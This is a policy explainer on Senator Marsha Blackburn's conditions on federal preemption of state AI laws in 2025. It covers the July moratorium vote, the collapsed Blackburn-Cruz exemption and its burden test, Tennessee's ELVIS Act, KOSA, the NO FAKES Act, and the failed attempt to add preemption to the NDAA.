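# Marsha Blackburn's child-safety and likeness conditions on federal AI preemption, late 2025

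## Which state laws did Blackburn want to protect, and why?

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, spent much of 2025 at odds with her party's leaders over artificial intelligence. President Trump and senior Republicans in Congress wanted federal law to override state AI laws. In July, Blackburn led the Senate in striking one such plan from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In November, House leaders planned to put an override into the annual defence bill, according to MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025). Blackburn reportedly insisted that any override leave in place state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's voice and likeness.

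Children's safety online and the Nashville music industry were already among Blackburn's core issues, according to *Marsha Blackburn*, a TIME profile (Chow, 2025). She had also announced in August that she was running for governor of Tennessee, whose ELVIS Act is the best-known state law against AI imitation of voices.

### Preemption, moratoriums and exemptions

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". According to *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for legislators, Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts can also find preemption implied, for instance where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves states no room, or where nobody could obey both the state and federal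 rules. Supporters of broad preemption want uniform rules for companies that operate nationally. Opponents answer that states need room to experiment and that state governments are more accountable to the people they regulate.

Congress often preempts state laws by replacing them with its own national rules, known as a federal standard. If it displaces state laws only on the topics its rules cover, this is subject-matter preemption. According to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, the moratorium proposed in summer 2025 would instead have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law that specifically targets AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. This was express preemption, but it would have barred enforcement of most state AI laws "without supplying a federal replacement", as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) put it. Americans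 for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group critical of the plan, warned of a "regulatory vacuum" in its *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025).

An exemption is a clause that leaves named kinds of state law in force despite preemption. Lawyers call it a savings clause, and the press usually calls it a carve-out. Congress can attach one to a moratorium or to a federal standard. The wording matters because judges have to decide which state laws fit the description. Adkins and his co-authors point out that a statute with an express preemption clause can still preempt other state laws by implication, so a state law that Congress did not mean to touch is not automatically safe.

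The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets Pentagon policy each year, matters here because it reliably passes. Fiscal 2025 was the 64th consecutive year for which Congress enacted one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Most bills fail, so members try to attach unrelated proposals to the NDAA. Roll Call's *NDAA a magnet for far-reaching amendments* (2022) reported that the House added provisions on crack cocaine, rabies, free tampons and the Grand Canyon to a single year's bill.

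The timetable also helped in 2025. The House passed its version of the defence bill on September 10, by 231 to 196, but the Senate was struggling to pass its own. Bloomberg Government's *Must-Pass Defense Policy Bill in Flux in Congress* (2025) reported that by late September lawmakers were considering going straight to final negotiations. Party leaders can add text during late negotiations, and a senator who dislikes the addition then has to vote on the whole bill.

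### The ELVIS Act

The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act passed both houses of Tennessee's legislature unanimously. Governor Bill Lee signed it on March 21, 2024, and it took effect that July. It amends a 1984 state law. *All Shook Up* (Rodgers, 2025), a note in the Tennessee Law Review, recounts that Tennessee passed the earlier law largely to stop people from making money out of Elvis Presley's identity without permission. The 1984 law gave everyone a property right in their name, photograph and likeness, but the right covered only commercial use.

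The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024) extends protection to a person's voice. It defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether the sound is the person's real voice or a simulation. The person does not have to be famous. Rodgers gives the example of a worker who clones a colleague's voice and passes the recording around the office. The act seems to apply because the colleagues would recognise the voice. No court had ruled on the quoted phrase when Rodgers wrote.

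A person or company is open to a civil suit for any of the following:

- knowingly using someone's name, photograph, voice or likeness, without consent, to advertise or sell something or to raise funds;
- publishing, performing, distributing or otherwise making available someone's voice or likeness, knowing that the use was unauthorised;
- distributing an algorithm, software, tool or service whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorise it.

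For a child the consent must come from a parent or guardian, and for a dead person from the estate or heirs.

The ban on unauthorised publication is the main extension, since it applies even without an advertisement or a sale. But it may cover voices more broadly than pictures. The legislature kept the 1984 definition of "likeness", which covers the use of a person's image "for commercial purposes", but put no such limit in its new definition of "voice".

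The clause on tools is the one that would concern AI companies. It clearly covers a model built to sing like one named artist. A general voice generator that could imitate anybody is a harder case, but on a plain reading it probably isn't covered, because the generator's main purpose is not to produce any particular person's voice.

Individuals can sue, and so can a record company that has an exclusive recording contract with an artist or an exclusive licence to distribute the artist's recordings. The Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), which marks the changes against the older statute, lists the remedies. Courts can stop the use and have the offending material seized and destroyed. The winner recovers actual damages plus any profits from the misuse, and three times that amount if the victim is a member of the armed forces. Unauthorised use is also a Class A misdemeanor.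 The rights last for ten years after the person's death, and longer if the heirs keep using them commercially.

The exceptions apply only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use. They cover news, public affairs and sports coverage; comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody; and fleeting or incidental uses. A film may portray a real person as himself or herself, unless its makers intend viewers to mistake it for an authentic recording of that person and viewers do. Newspapers, broadcasters and billboard owners that carry an offending advertisement are liable only if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the use was unauthorised.

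Nashville wanted these protections because a cloned voice competes with the singer who owns the original. Rodgers describes an AI-generated "leak" of Taylor Swift's song "Fortnight" on TikTok that many listeners thought was real. Some people later said they preferred it. *PHOTOS* (2024), the Tennessee Governor's office's signing announcement, credited the state's music industry with more than 61,617 jobs and $5.8 billion of economic output. It said the older law did not specifically address AI services that let users make fake works in someone else's voice. The supporters it listed included the performing-rights societies ASCAP and BMI and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The head of the record companies' trade association said he looked forward to Congress acting too.

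The ELVIS Act does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". If a moratorium covers only laws that specifically target AI, Tennessee could argue that most of the act survives, though its clause on algorithms and tools would be most at risk. Blackburn did not rely on that argument. Her July 2025 article, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators*, listed the ELVIS Act first among the state safeguards she thought Congress had been right to leave alone.

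### State laws on children's safety

Blackburn wanted to protect a loose and growing collection of state child-safety laws, with no single statute that protects children as the ELVIS Act protects singers. This makes it hard to define which laws an exemption should cover.

Some of the state laws deal with AI-made sexual abuse material. In her July article, Blackburn praised Arkansas for protecting its residents from AI-generated explicit images of real people, including children. Other laws concern the design of platforms and devices. An October 2025 CNBC story, reposted by The News Trenders (2025), mentioned labels about the mental risks of social media apps, age-verification tools in app stores, and new safeguards around chatbots. It added that Utah and Texas had signed laws with AI protections for minors.

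Chatbots were the newest worry and, by that autumn, perhaps the most pressing. Blackburn told CNBC that legislators were increasingly hearing from parents whose children could not "unsee" what they had been through with chatbots. That same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said his company would be able to "safely relax" most of its restrictions.

In July 2025, Blackburn said that more than two dozen states had enacted AI safeguards within the past year. That count includes laws that are not about child safety, such as North Dakota's ban on stalking people with AI-powered robots and drones, so the number of states with new child-safety laws must be smaller.

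Many laws that protect children online are not AI laws in the ordinary sense. An app store can check ages without AI, and a warning label on a social media app applies regardless of what software chooses the posts. Whether preempting "AI laws" would affect these laws depends on how the term is defined. Americans for Responsible Innovation feared that the summer moratorium's broad language could also override state rules on "other algorithmic-based technologies," which could plausibly include social media feeds.

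### The two federal bills: KOSA and NO FAKES

Blackburn had federal bills on both subjects. The Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, which she first introduced in 2022 and has championed with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make social media companies protect minors through default safety and privacy settings and stronger parental controls. Its Senate version also contains a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to minors. The Senate passed KOSA by 91 to 3 in the previous Congress, but the bill stalled in the House, partly over the duty of care, according to The Washington Times (2026). Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lobbied against the bill. Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced it, this time with the Senate leaders of both parties, and in October 2025 she said she was still "hopeful" that the House would take it up. House Republicans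 later proposed a version without the duty of care.

The NO FAKES Act resembles a national version of Tennessee's ELVIS Act. It would give people rights over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness, and would make individuals and companies liable for distributing replicas without permission. Blackburn introduced it with the Democratic senator Chris Coons and House members from both parties. In May 2025 she led a hearing to press for it, according to her Senate office's *Data Privacy* page. It had not become law by that autumn. A Tennessee singer whose voice someone cloned could use the ELVIS Act, but would have no federal equivalent if Congress preempted the state law.

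### Blackburn's earlier support for preemption

Blackburn's record suggests support for federal preemption rather than for states' rights. She told The Washington Times that she had advocated preemption since 2012, when she and Peter Welch, a Democrat, filed an online privacy bill in the House. According to LegiScan's *US HB1770* (2015), a data-breach bill that the two sponsored in 2015 would have preempted state laws on information security and breach notification but left companies liable under common law.

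Her best-known effort of this kind was the BROWSER Act of 2017. It would have required internet providers and online services such as search engines to get users' permission before using or disclosing sensitive information, including browsing history, health data and anything about children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission would have enforced it. Section 7 would have barred states from keeping or enforcing any law on the privacy of user information against the covered companies. That section had no exemptions, even for state laws on children's data.

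In *So-Called Privacy Bill Would Actually Innoculate ISPs Against Strong Privacy Protections*, the American Civil Liberties Union objected at the time that the bill would override states even where they set higher standards than Congress. At least 17 states had introduced privacy bills after Congress repealed federal rules for internet providers, a repeal Blackburn had introduced. The episode is hard to reconcile with her later warnings about gaps in protection.

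She did much the same with net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. After federal regulators repealed their rules in December 2017, she proposed a narrower set of federal rules and a ban on any state law about internet access service. Route Fifty's *Blackburn Seeks to ‘Preempt State Law With Respect to Internet Openness’* (2017) called the preemption language "both vague and broad". When she brought the BROWSER Act to the Senate in 2019, where it died in committee, she complained that states and even cities were "adding more complexity to the problem" with their own privacy rules. In a speech published by her office (2019), she asked for "one set of rules and one regulator".

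Still, each of these bills included federal rules, even if her critics thought them weak. She objected to the 2025 moratorium because it had none. At CNBC's AI summit in Nashville in October 2025, she called moving forward with a federal preemption standard "imperative", according to a news story that her office released as *Blackburn to CNBC* (2025). In the same story, she said that states had stepped in because Congress had failed to pass preemptive legislation, and that "we have to have the states standing in the gap" until it did.

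Blackburn's July article named KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and a federal framework for online privacy as the measures that would close the gap. She wrote that states had "every right" to act until Congress passed preemptive laws of that kind. She later told The Washington Times that stopping states from enforcing existing laws while waiting for Congress was a "really bad idea". On this view, the ELVIS Act and state child-safety laws needed an exemption only until her own bills passed, and she would then have been content for federal law to replace them.

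## Why did the exemption offered in summer 2025 fail?

Blackburn obtained the exemption on June 29, 2025, and abandoned it the next day. Its text listed the state laws she wanted to protect, but a condition later in the same sentence would probably have left many of them unprotected.

### A moratorium inside a budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute first proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025). The next spring Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed a ten-year version for President Trump's tax-cut bill. The House passed the bill, but two weeks later Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she would have voted no had she known the provision was there, according to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed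 the AI moratorium*.

The Senate could pass the budget bill by a simple majority, but its Byrd Rule bars provisions in such bills that mainly concern something other than the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His first version would have barred states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband programme. In late June he narrowed the condition to $500 million in new funds for AI infrastructure and renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", according to MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions comply with the rule, allowed the revised version.

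The text now appeared to let a state keep its AI laws by turning down the money. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could force states to take the funds because he had to approve their broadband plans. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) pointed out another risk. The text barred states that met the funding criteria from enforcing their AI laws and did not leave enforcement of that ban to the Commerce Department, so a company facing a state AI law could probably sue to block it.

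Blackburn opposed the moratorium early. At a June press conference with Cantwell and Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, she called the ELVIS Act "groundbreaking work" and asked people to consider what would happen to artists during ten years without enforcement, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*. In May, Skrmetti had helped lead a letter against the moratorium from 40 state attorneys general of both parties.

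### Blackburn's two-year draft

Blackburn also privately offered Cruz an alternative. Her draft, which the news site Axios saw, would have cut the moratorium from ten years to two and exempted existing state AI laws such as the ELVIS Act, rules on civil torts (wrongs for which people can sue), and laws on children's online safety. Axios did not mention any test of how heavily those laws burden AI.

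The draft would have made the moratorium far weaker. If it spared every existing AI law, as Axios's wording suggests, the moratorium would have blocked only new state laws that the other exemptions didn't cover. That may be why Cruz did not adopt it, although he did not answer Axios's request for comment.

Blackburn's spokesperson, Audrey Cook, said that the senator did not plan to offer the draft as an amendment and "remains opposed to the provision". She said Blackburn would work with Cruz to avoid blocking states "without a national standard in place". But the draft would have blocked some state laws without a national standard, though only for two years. The draft makes most sense as a fallback in case Cruz had enough votes to pass the provision.

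Opponents of the provision may well have had the votes to strike it. Most of the Senate's 47 Democrats seemed ready to do so, which meant opponents needed about four of the 53 Republicans. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported on June 27 that Josh Hawley of Missouri had vowed to get the provision removed and had signed a letter against it. The same day, 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to take it out.

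### The deal of June 29

Two days later, on a Sunday, Blackburn announced an agreement with Cruz. The moratorium would last five years, still depend on the $500 million, and exempt several kinds of state law. She said she was "pleased" that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. KOSA may also have influenced her. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, cites a Politico report that she agreed partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance her bill.

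The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* reproduces the exemption clause. The clause covers any "generally applicable law or regulation", such as laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It also covers "a body of common law", meaning rules that judges develop case by case, such as negligence law. But the law must be one "that may address without undue or disproportionate burden" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, so as "to reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purpose of the law or regulation".

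The exemption listed both publicity rights and voices, but it might not have protected the ELVIS Act. Gross (2025), in *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill’s ‘vote-a-rama’*, reported that Tennessee could go on enforcing the act, but a court would also have to consider how heavily it burdens AI compared with everything else. Its clause on algorithms and tools applies almost entirely to the makers of voice-cloning software. Its ban on unauthorised publication is broader and presumably covers human impressionists too, but most of the people it catches would probably be using AI.

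Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a LawAI commentary published on the night of the deal, concluded that the act would probably lose its protection. They wrote that laws like it "almost exclusively target AI systems and outputs". This is slightly overstated, because the act also protects real recordings and does not mention AI. A sympathetic judge might have spared the parts that apply to everybody, but their conclusion is hard to dispute for the clause on tools. The privacy group EPIC (2025) similarly argued that many laws written against AI harms burden AI disproportionately "by necessity".

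Tennessee's likeness law would have been much more likely to qualify for the exemption in its pre-2024 form, which did not cover voices. An advertiser who put a singer's face on a billboard without consent broke that law whether the picture came from a camera, a paintbrush or an image generator. Because the law placed no heavier burden on AI companies than on anyone else, the exemption would almost certainly have applied.

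State child-safety laws divide in the same way. A ban on possessing sexual images of children can apply however someone made them. A law against addictive social media feeds regulates the automated decision systems that choose the posts. Cantwell's office also listed a New York proposal to make chatbot companies give out suicide-hotline details when self-harm comes up, and a Minnesota proposal to keep minors from using companion chatbots recreationally. Both would fall almost entirely on AI companies. The exemption therefore protected laws that predated these technologies better than laws that states had written to address their harms.

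### Did the condition apply to the whole list?

The words about burden could also be read as limiting only the common law, because they come directly after "a body of common law". Publicity and child-safety statutes would then be exempt however much they burdened AI.

Arnold and Bullock thought this unlikely. They argued first that the comma separating the condition from the list suggests that the condition governs every item. They also argued that common law is general by nature and would rarely burden AI disproportionately, whereas a statute such as the ELVIS Act easily could, so it would be odd to apply the condition only to common law. The end of the clause also supports their reading, because it refers to the purpose of "the law or regulation", the same words that introduce the statutes.

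The comma is weak support, however, because Cantwell's release prints the clause without it. The omission may be a copying error, but a court could have relied partly on that comma to decide whether the ELVIS Act survived.

Even under the reading more favourable to Blackburn, the listed statutes still had to be "generally applicable". Cantwell's office argued that old robocall laws would fail this test because they treat automatic dialling machines differently from human callers. Arkansas has had such a law since 1981. By the same logic, the ELVIS Act's clause on algorithms and tools might fail too, unless judges decided that the mention of publicity rights protected it. Under either reading, the common law would remain subject to the burden test. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* quotes the AFL-CIO, a union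 federation, which called the amendment "dangerously worse than the original" for this reason. Parents who sue a chatbot company for negligence rely on common law, so the more favourable reading would have helped them less than it would have helped singers.

The earlier Senate text exempted generally applicable laws without any burden test. The deal added one, which may have weakened the protection of laws that were never in dispute. Arnold and Bullock gave facial recognition and data protection laws as examples.

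The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the wording. It argued that the new list merely clarified an existing exemption and that the condition would not undo it. It predicted that states would find ways to "contort" the exemption and pass AI rules under other names. That is a fair worry for a supporter of the moratorium, since a legislature can describe many AI laws as child protection, and it probably also explains why Cruz wanted some condition. But the R Street piece offers no reading of the sentence under which the ELVIS Act clearly passes the test.

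If companies could sue to block enforcement, as LawAI expected, they could have tied up a state law for much of the five years while courts decided what "undue" meant, even if they did not win every case.

### The withdrawal and the vote

The deal lasted about a day. By early afternoon on Monday, June 30, Republican-connected lobbyists were hearing that Blackburn might try to strike the whole provision, according to Nguyen. At around 8 p.m., Blackburn confirmed she had withdrawn from the deal. She thanked Cruz for his efforts but said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", Axios (2025) reported. When Axios asked whether she was negotiating further changes, a spokesperson said she now supported removing the provision. About an hour later, she filed an amendment to remove it, with Cantwell as a co-sponsor.

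On the Senate floor that night, Blackburn argued that states had acted where Congress had not (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). The Senate adopted her amendment 99–1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1 (Senate Press Gallery, 2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against. He opposed the budget bill as a whole and had just announced that he would not seek reelection.

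The moratorium was far more popular than the margin makes it look. Cruz voted to remove it once he saw that he had lost. In Nguyen's count late on Monday, Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky joined the Democrats to make 50 votes against it, before Susan Collins of Maine gave them a majority. Two other Republicans, Ron Johnson and Jerry Moran, had also looked likely to vote against the moratorium, so it might have failed even without Blackburn. Still, many people in Washington had thought her agreement on Sunday settled the matter. Once she withdrew her support, other Republicans had little reason to defend the exemption she had sponsored.

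Cruz said the deal could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. He said it "protected kids and protected the rights of creative artists" and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). He blamed "outside interests", among them China, California's Democratic governor and a teachers' union leader, but did not mention the Republican governors and attorneys general who had also objected.

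Trump's support is hard to gauge. He may well have praised the deal to Cruz in private, but he did not back it publicly when it might have mattered. Mike Davis, a conservative activist who opposed the moratorium, says he texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. After the vote, the White House said Trump was "fully supportive" of the bill without the provision.

### Why did Blackburn change her mind?

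Blackburn blamed "problems with the language", and the timing supports her. Arnold and Bullock published their analysis just before 10 p.m. on Sunday, and advocacy groups took it to Senate leaders on Monday, according to Transformer. The same day, more than 130 organisations, many of them concerned with children's safety, sent the Senate a letter making the same objection. In an analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan wrote that the letter apparently sparked her reversal. This is consistent with Blackburn's explanation, since the letter largely criticised the wording.

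Pressure from state officials explains the timing less well. Blackburn later cited the opposition of 37 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, but the attorneys general had written in May and the governors on June 27, and she made the deal anyway. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session* reported that Republican governors also joined the outcry against the compromise itself. Their objections probably made it easier for her to abandon the deal but didn't cause her reversal between Sunday and Monday.

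Steve Bannon, the podcaster and former Trump aide, claimed a larger role, telling Nguyen that he had called Blackburn on Monday morning and promised her his audience's support. Davis said that 3,000 people contacted senators' offices 9,000 times. Blackburn's spokesperson disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. His campaign must have made the deal harder to keep, but Bannon and Davis were also attacking the loophole, so their involvement doesn't show that she cared about something else.

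It is unclear whether better wording would have kept Blackburn's support. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that she left when Cruz refused to remove the burden test, which implies that she would have accepted a five-year moratorium with an unconditional exemption. Her two-year draft also suggests this. But in her withdrawal statement, she said that until Congress passed KOSA and an online privacy law, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". Taken literally, that rules out any moratorium before those laws passed, including the one she had praised the day before. The burden test probably made her leave, and her older demand for federal rules first then gave her a reason not to return to the negotiations.

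Backing out of the deal hurt Blackburn's own bills. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that it had "frozen whatever momentum was left" behind KOSA, which needed the goodwill of both Cruz and Guthrie. Blackburn said she remained "fully committed" to working with Cruz and the House committee on the bill. Guthrie had not given up on overriding state AI laws, and said "We're still gonna work it," according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

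## What did Blackburn ask for in late 2025, and how much did it matter?

Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws less than five months after the July vote, this time through the NDAA. They dropped the attempt on December 2 without publishing any text. Blackburn reportedly insisted on an exemption for state child-safety and likeness laws, while her office called publicly for federal protections. Her stance made the leaders' task harder, but the attempt would probably have failed anyway.

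### What Blackburn and her office said

The evidence that Blackburn demanded an exemption comes only from press reports, so its scope is unclear. She may have wanted to spare every state law on those subjects, or only the laws already in force. It is also unclear whether she would have accepted another test of how heavily a law burdens AI, after one undid her June deal with Ted Cruz. The private draft that Axios saw in June doesn't settle these questions, because she wrote it before the deal collapsed and had good reason to ask for more afterwards.

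In early December, when the attempt was already collapsing, a spokesperson for Blackburn told Fox News that the senator wanted a federal framework designed to "protect children, consumers, creators, and conservatives". The spokesperson said Blackburn would continue her "decade-long effort" to pass federal standards and rein in technology companies that prey on children for profit. "Creators" presumably includes the singers whom the ELVIS Act protects. But in the remarks that Fox published, the spokesperson did not ask for an exemption or mention the defence bill.

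Talk of Blackburn's "conditions" can blur together three demands that would lead to very different laws:

- **An exemption.** Congress could pass a bare moratorium, and the ELVIS Act would survive it.
- **Federal protections first.** Congress could not override state laws until it had passed KOSA, the NO FAKES Act or something similar.
- **A trade.** Congress would pass preemption and federal protections together, and the new federal rules might then replace the ELVIS Act.

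The evidence best supports the reading that Blackburn wanted Congress to pass federal protections before overriding state laws. The spokesperson's statement to Fox fits this reading, although it did not specify the order. Blackburn had been clearer when she left the June deal and again in October, saying that states had to be free to act until Congress passed its own protections. The reported exemption makes sense as a fallback that would let Tennessee keep its laws if her colleagues insisted on overriding state laws before writing federal ones.

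There is less evidence that Blackburn wanted a trade in November. Republican leaders considered offering one, but that does not show that she had asked for it. She moved toward one soon afterwards. On December 19 she outlined a bill to create "one rulebook" for AI (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By June 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), she was leading talks with the White House on a package that paired preemption with KOSA and other technology bills.

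Blackburn's call for federal protections seems to cover both the defence bill and a separate bill. Her office drew no distinction between them, and a singer or a parent would lose the same state law whichever bill displaced it. A separate bill could contain a full set of federal rules, but the negotiators on the defence bill had only a few weeks left, so an exemption was the more realistic request there.

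### Scalise's attempt

Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, disclosed the plan on Monday, November 17. When Punchbowl News asked him about technology policy in the defence bill, he said that Republican leaders were "still looking at trying to do that". *ALERT* (2025), a press release from the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, reproduces much of the story. Punchbowl's reporters thought it would be "a really big lift". Scalise would need at least some of the members who had struck the moratorium from the budget bill, and leaders don't like additions that lose votes for the defence bill.

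The same story shows that Blackburn's views were not unusual even among supporters of preemption. Some of them had said the next attempt should leave more state laws in place or supply federal standards. Moderate Democrats and several conservative Republicans were open to a federal AI law that displaced state laws, but not to a blanket pause on state laws without a federal law to replace them.

Neither the House nor the Senate had put preemption in its own version of the defence bill, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Last Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak Into the NDAA* pointed out. Scalise therefore had to add it during final negotiations.

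Trump joined in on November 18 with a Truth Social post demanding "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", and promised that it could be one that "protects children". He would accept it in the defence bill or a separate one. The promise about children was a concession to the argument Blackburn and many others had made in the summer, but he did not say how the standard would protect them or whether any state law would survive.

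Trump was less conciliatory the next day. At an investment forum, he complained of "very good, very well-meaning senators" who thought every state should have a say, and said "We're not going to do that," according to the Politico newsletter *For Saudi Arabia, data centers are the new oil* (Miller, 2025). He didn't name the senators, but Blackburn and Josh Hawley are the most likely candidates.

Scalise led the effort with David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI. They wanted to head off new regulation in New York and California, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Cruz and Scalise showed draft language to colleagues, according to an Axios report cited in Adams's *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (2025). Two advocacy groups wrote to Scalise asking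 him to release the draft, but he never did.

Several drafts were probably circulating. Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025) reported that the ideas under discussion on November 20 ranged from limited preemption to text modelled on California's major new AI law. This may explain why journalists described the plan differently. Bloomberg wrote of preempting "some" state laws. The Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House* described a temporary ban on new state laws, and Belanger (2025), in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, said the ban would last ten years. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* described an override of most state AI laws without a federal framework to replace them.

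Without a text, outsiders cannot tell whether any draft would have spared the ELVIS Act. The best hint of an exemption comes from *AI Rulemaking Power Struggle Intensifies*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle. According to the summary, negotiators were reportedly exploring a narrower approach that could preserve areas such as child safety and transparency. This account is second-hand and does not mention voices or likenesses, the other half of what Blackburn reportedly wanted.

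### Adding child-safety bills

Republican leaders also considered combining preemption with new federal rules on children's online safety, according to a Politico report cited in Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). KOSA was Blackburn's own bill, but the House and Senate now had two quite different bills under that name, so the offer was easier for her to refuse than it first seemed.

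Blackburn's Senate version imposes a duty of care, regulates design features such as infinite scroll, and addresses a wide range of harms. House Republicans dropped the duty of care and chose a narrower list of harms that includes sexual exploitation, drug sales and gambling, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV OnPoint* (2025). *The tech battles won't slow down in 2026* (Areas Munhoz and Brody, 2025) explains that the House bill would instead require platforms to have a plan for tackling those harms.

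Under a duty of care, a platform can break the law whatever its written policies say. A platform that only needs a plan has a much easier defence, because it can point to the plan. House Republicans argued that courts would strike down the duty of care. That is a serious concern, since a blocked law protects no children, but Blackburn had kept the duty in her bill despite years of opposition to it.

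Children's advocates complained that the House version also went too far in overriding similar state laws, Areas Munhoz and Brody reported. If it had been attached to AI preemption, states would have lost some of their child-safety laws as well as AI laws, in return for federal rules weaker than the ones Blackburn had proposed. The reported plan also contained nothing for singers. She would have had little reason to accept it under any of her three demands.

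Some conservatives objected to combining child safety with preemption. The Daily Signal's opinion article *Don’t Let Big Tech Hold America’s Kids Hostage* called on Congress to take preemption out of the defence bill (NDAA) and to consider child safety separately from both. It cited a poll by the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov in which voters opposed putting preemption in the bill by three to one. Few voters can have followed the issue closely, so the margin probably depended a good deal on how the pollsters described it.

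The timetable was also an obstacle. A House subcommittee took up KOSA and 18 other children's bills on December 2, two days before leaders expected to release the text of the NDAA. The subcommittee approved the package quickly, but the full committee was unlikely to consider it until early 2026. Cruz's staff said he would take up KOSA once the House had settled its differences. To put these bills in the NDAA, leaders would have had to skip most of that process and choose between the two versions of KOSA themselves.

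### Why the attempt failed

Senate Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota was already doubtful at the start of that week. The Washington Examiner reported that he called the moratorium "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in". He thought the White House was looking for something "that works but preserves states' rights", which suggests the drafts did not yet do both.

On Tuesday, December 2, Scalise conceded to reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). He also told The Hill, as quoted by PYMNTS, that preemption was a bill "you have to build a separate coalition on". In other words, he did not have the votes, and Blackburn was only one of the people whose support he lacked.

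The committees in charge of the defence bill, the NDAA, were a bigger obstacle. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said he would oppose the addition. He said that unrelated measures customarily go into the NDAA only when the "four corners of the committees of jurisdiction" agree, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. These are the chair and the senior minority member of the relevant committee in each chamber. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, also rejected the language, as a giveaway to large technology companies.

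Miller reported that the commerce committees would probably also have had to agree on AI. Maria Cantwell, on the Senate committee, would almost certainly have refused. Blackburn held none of the four positions, so Scalise could not have met Rogers's condition even by giving her everything she wanted.

Leaders can ignore a custom, but they wanted to take little risk. Everett (2025), in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*, reported on December 1 that they would not let the AI dispute stop the defence bill from passing. That gave every determined group of opponents some leverage, because the leaders would rather drop the provision than find out how many votes it would lose them.

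Democrats had the most leverage because, as Lima-Strong (2025) noted in *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws*, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. If all 53 Republicans voted for a bill, it would need seven Democrats. Without Blackburn it would need eight, and without Hawley and Ron Johnson as well it would need ten. Blackburn's own vote therefore changed the count less than the Democrats' did. These numbers are only a rough guide, since many senators would vote for a defence bill that contained something they disliked, and it is not clear that Blackburn would have voted against the whole bill over AI.

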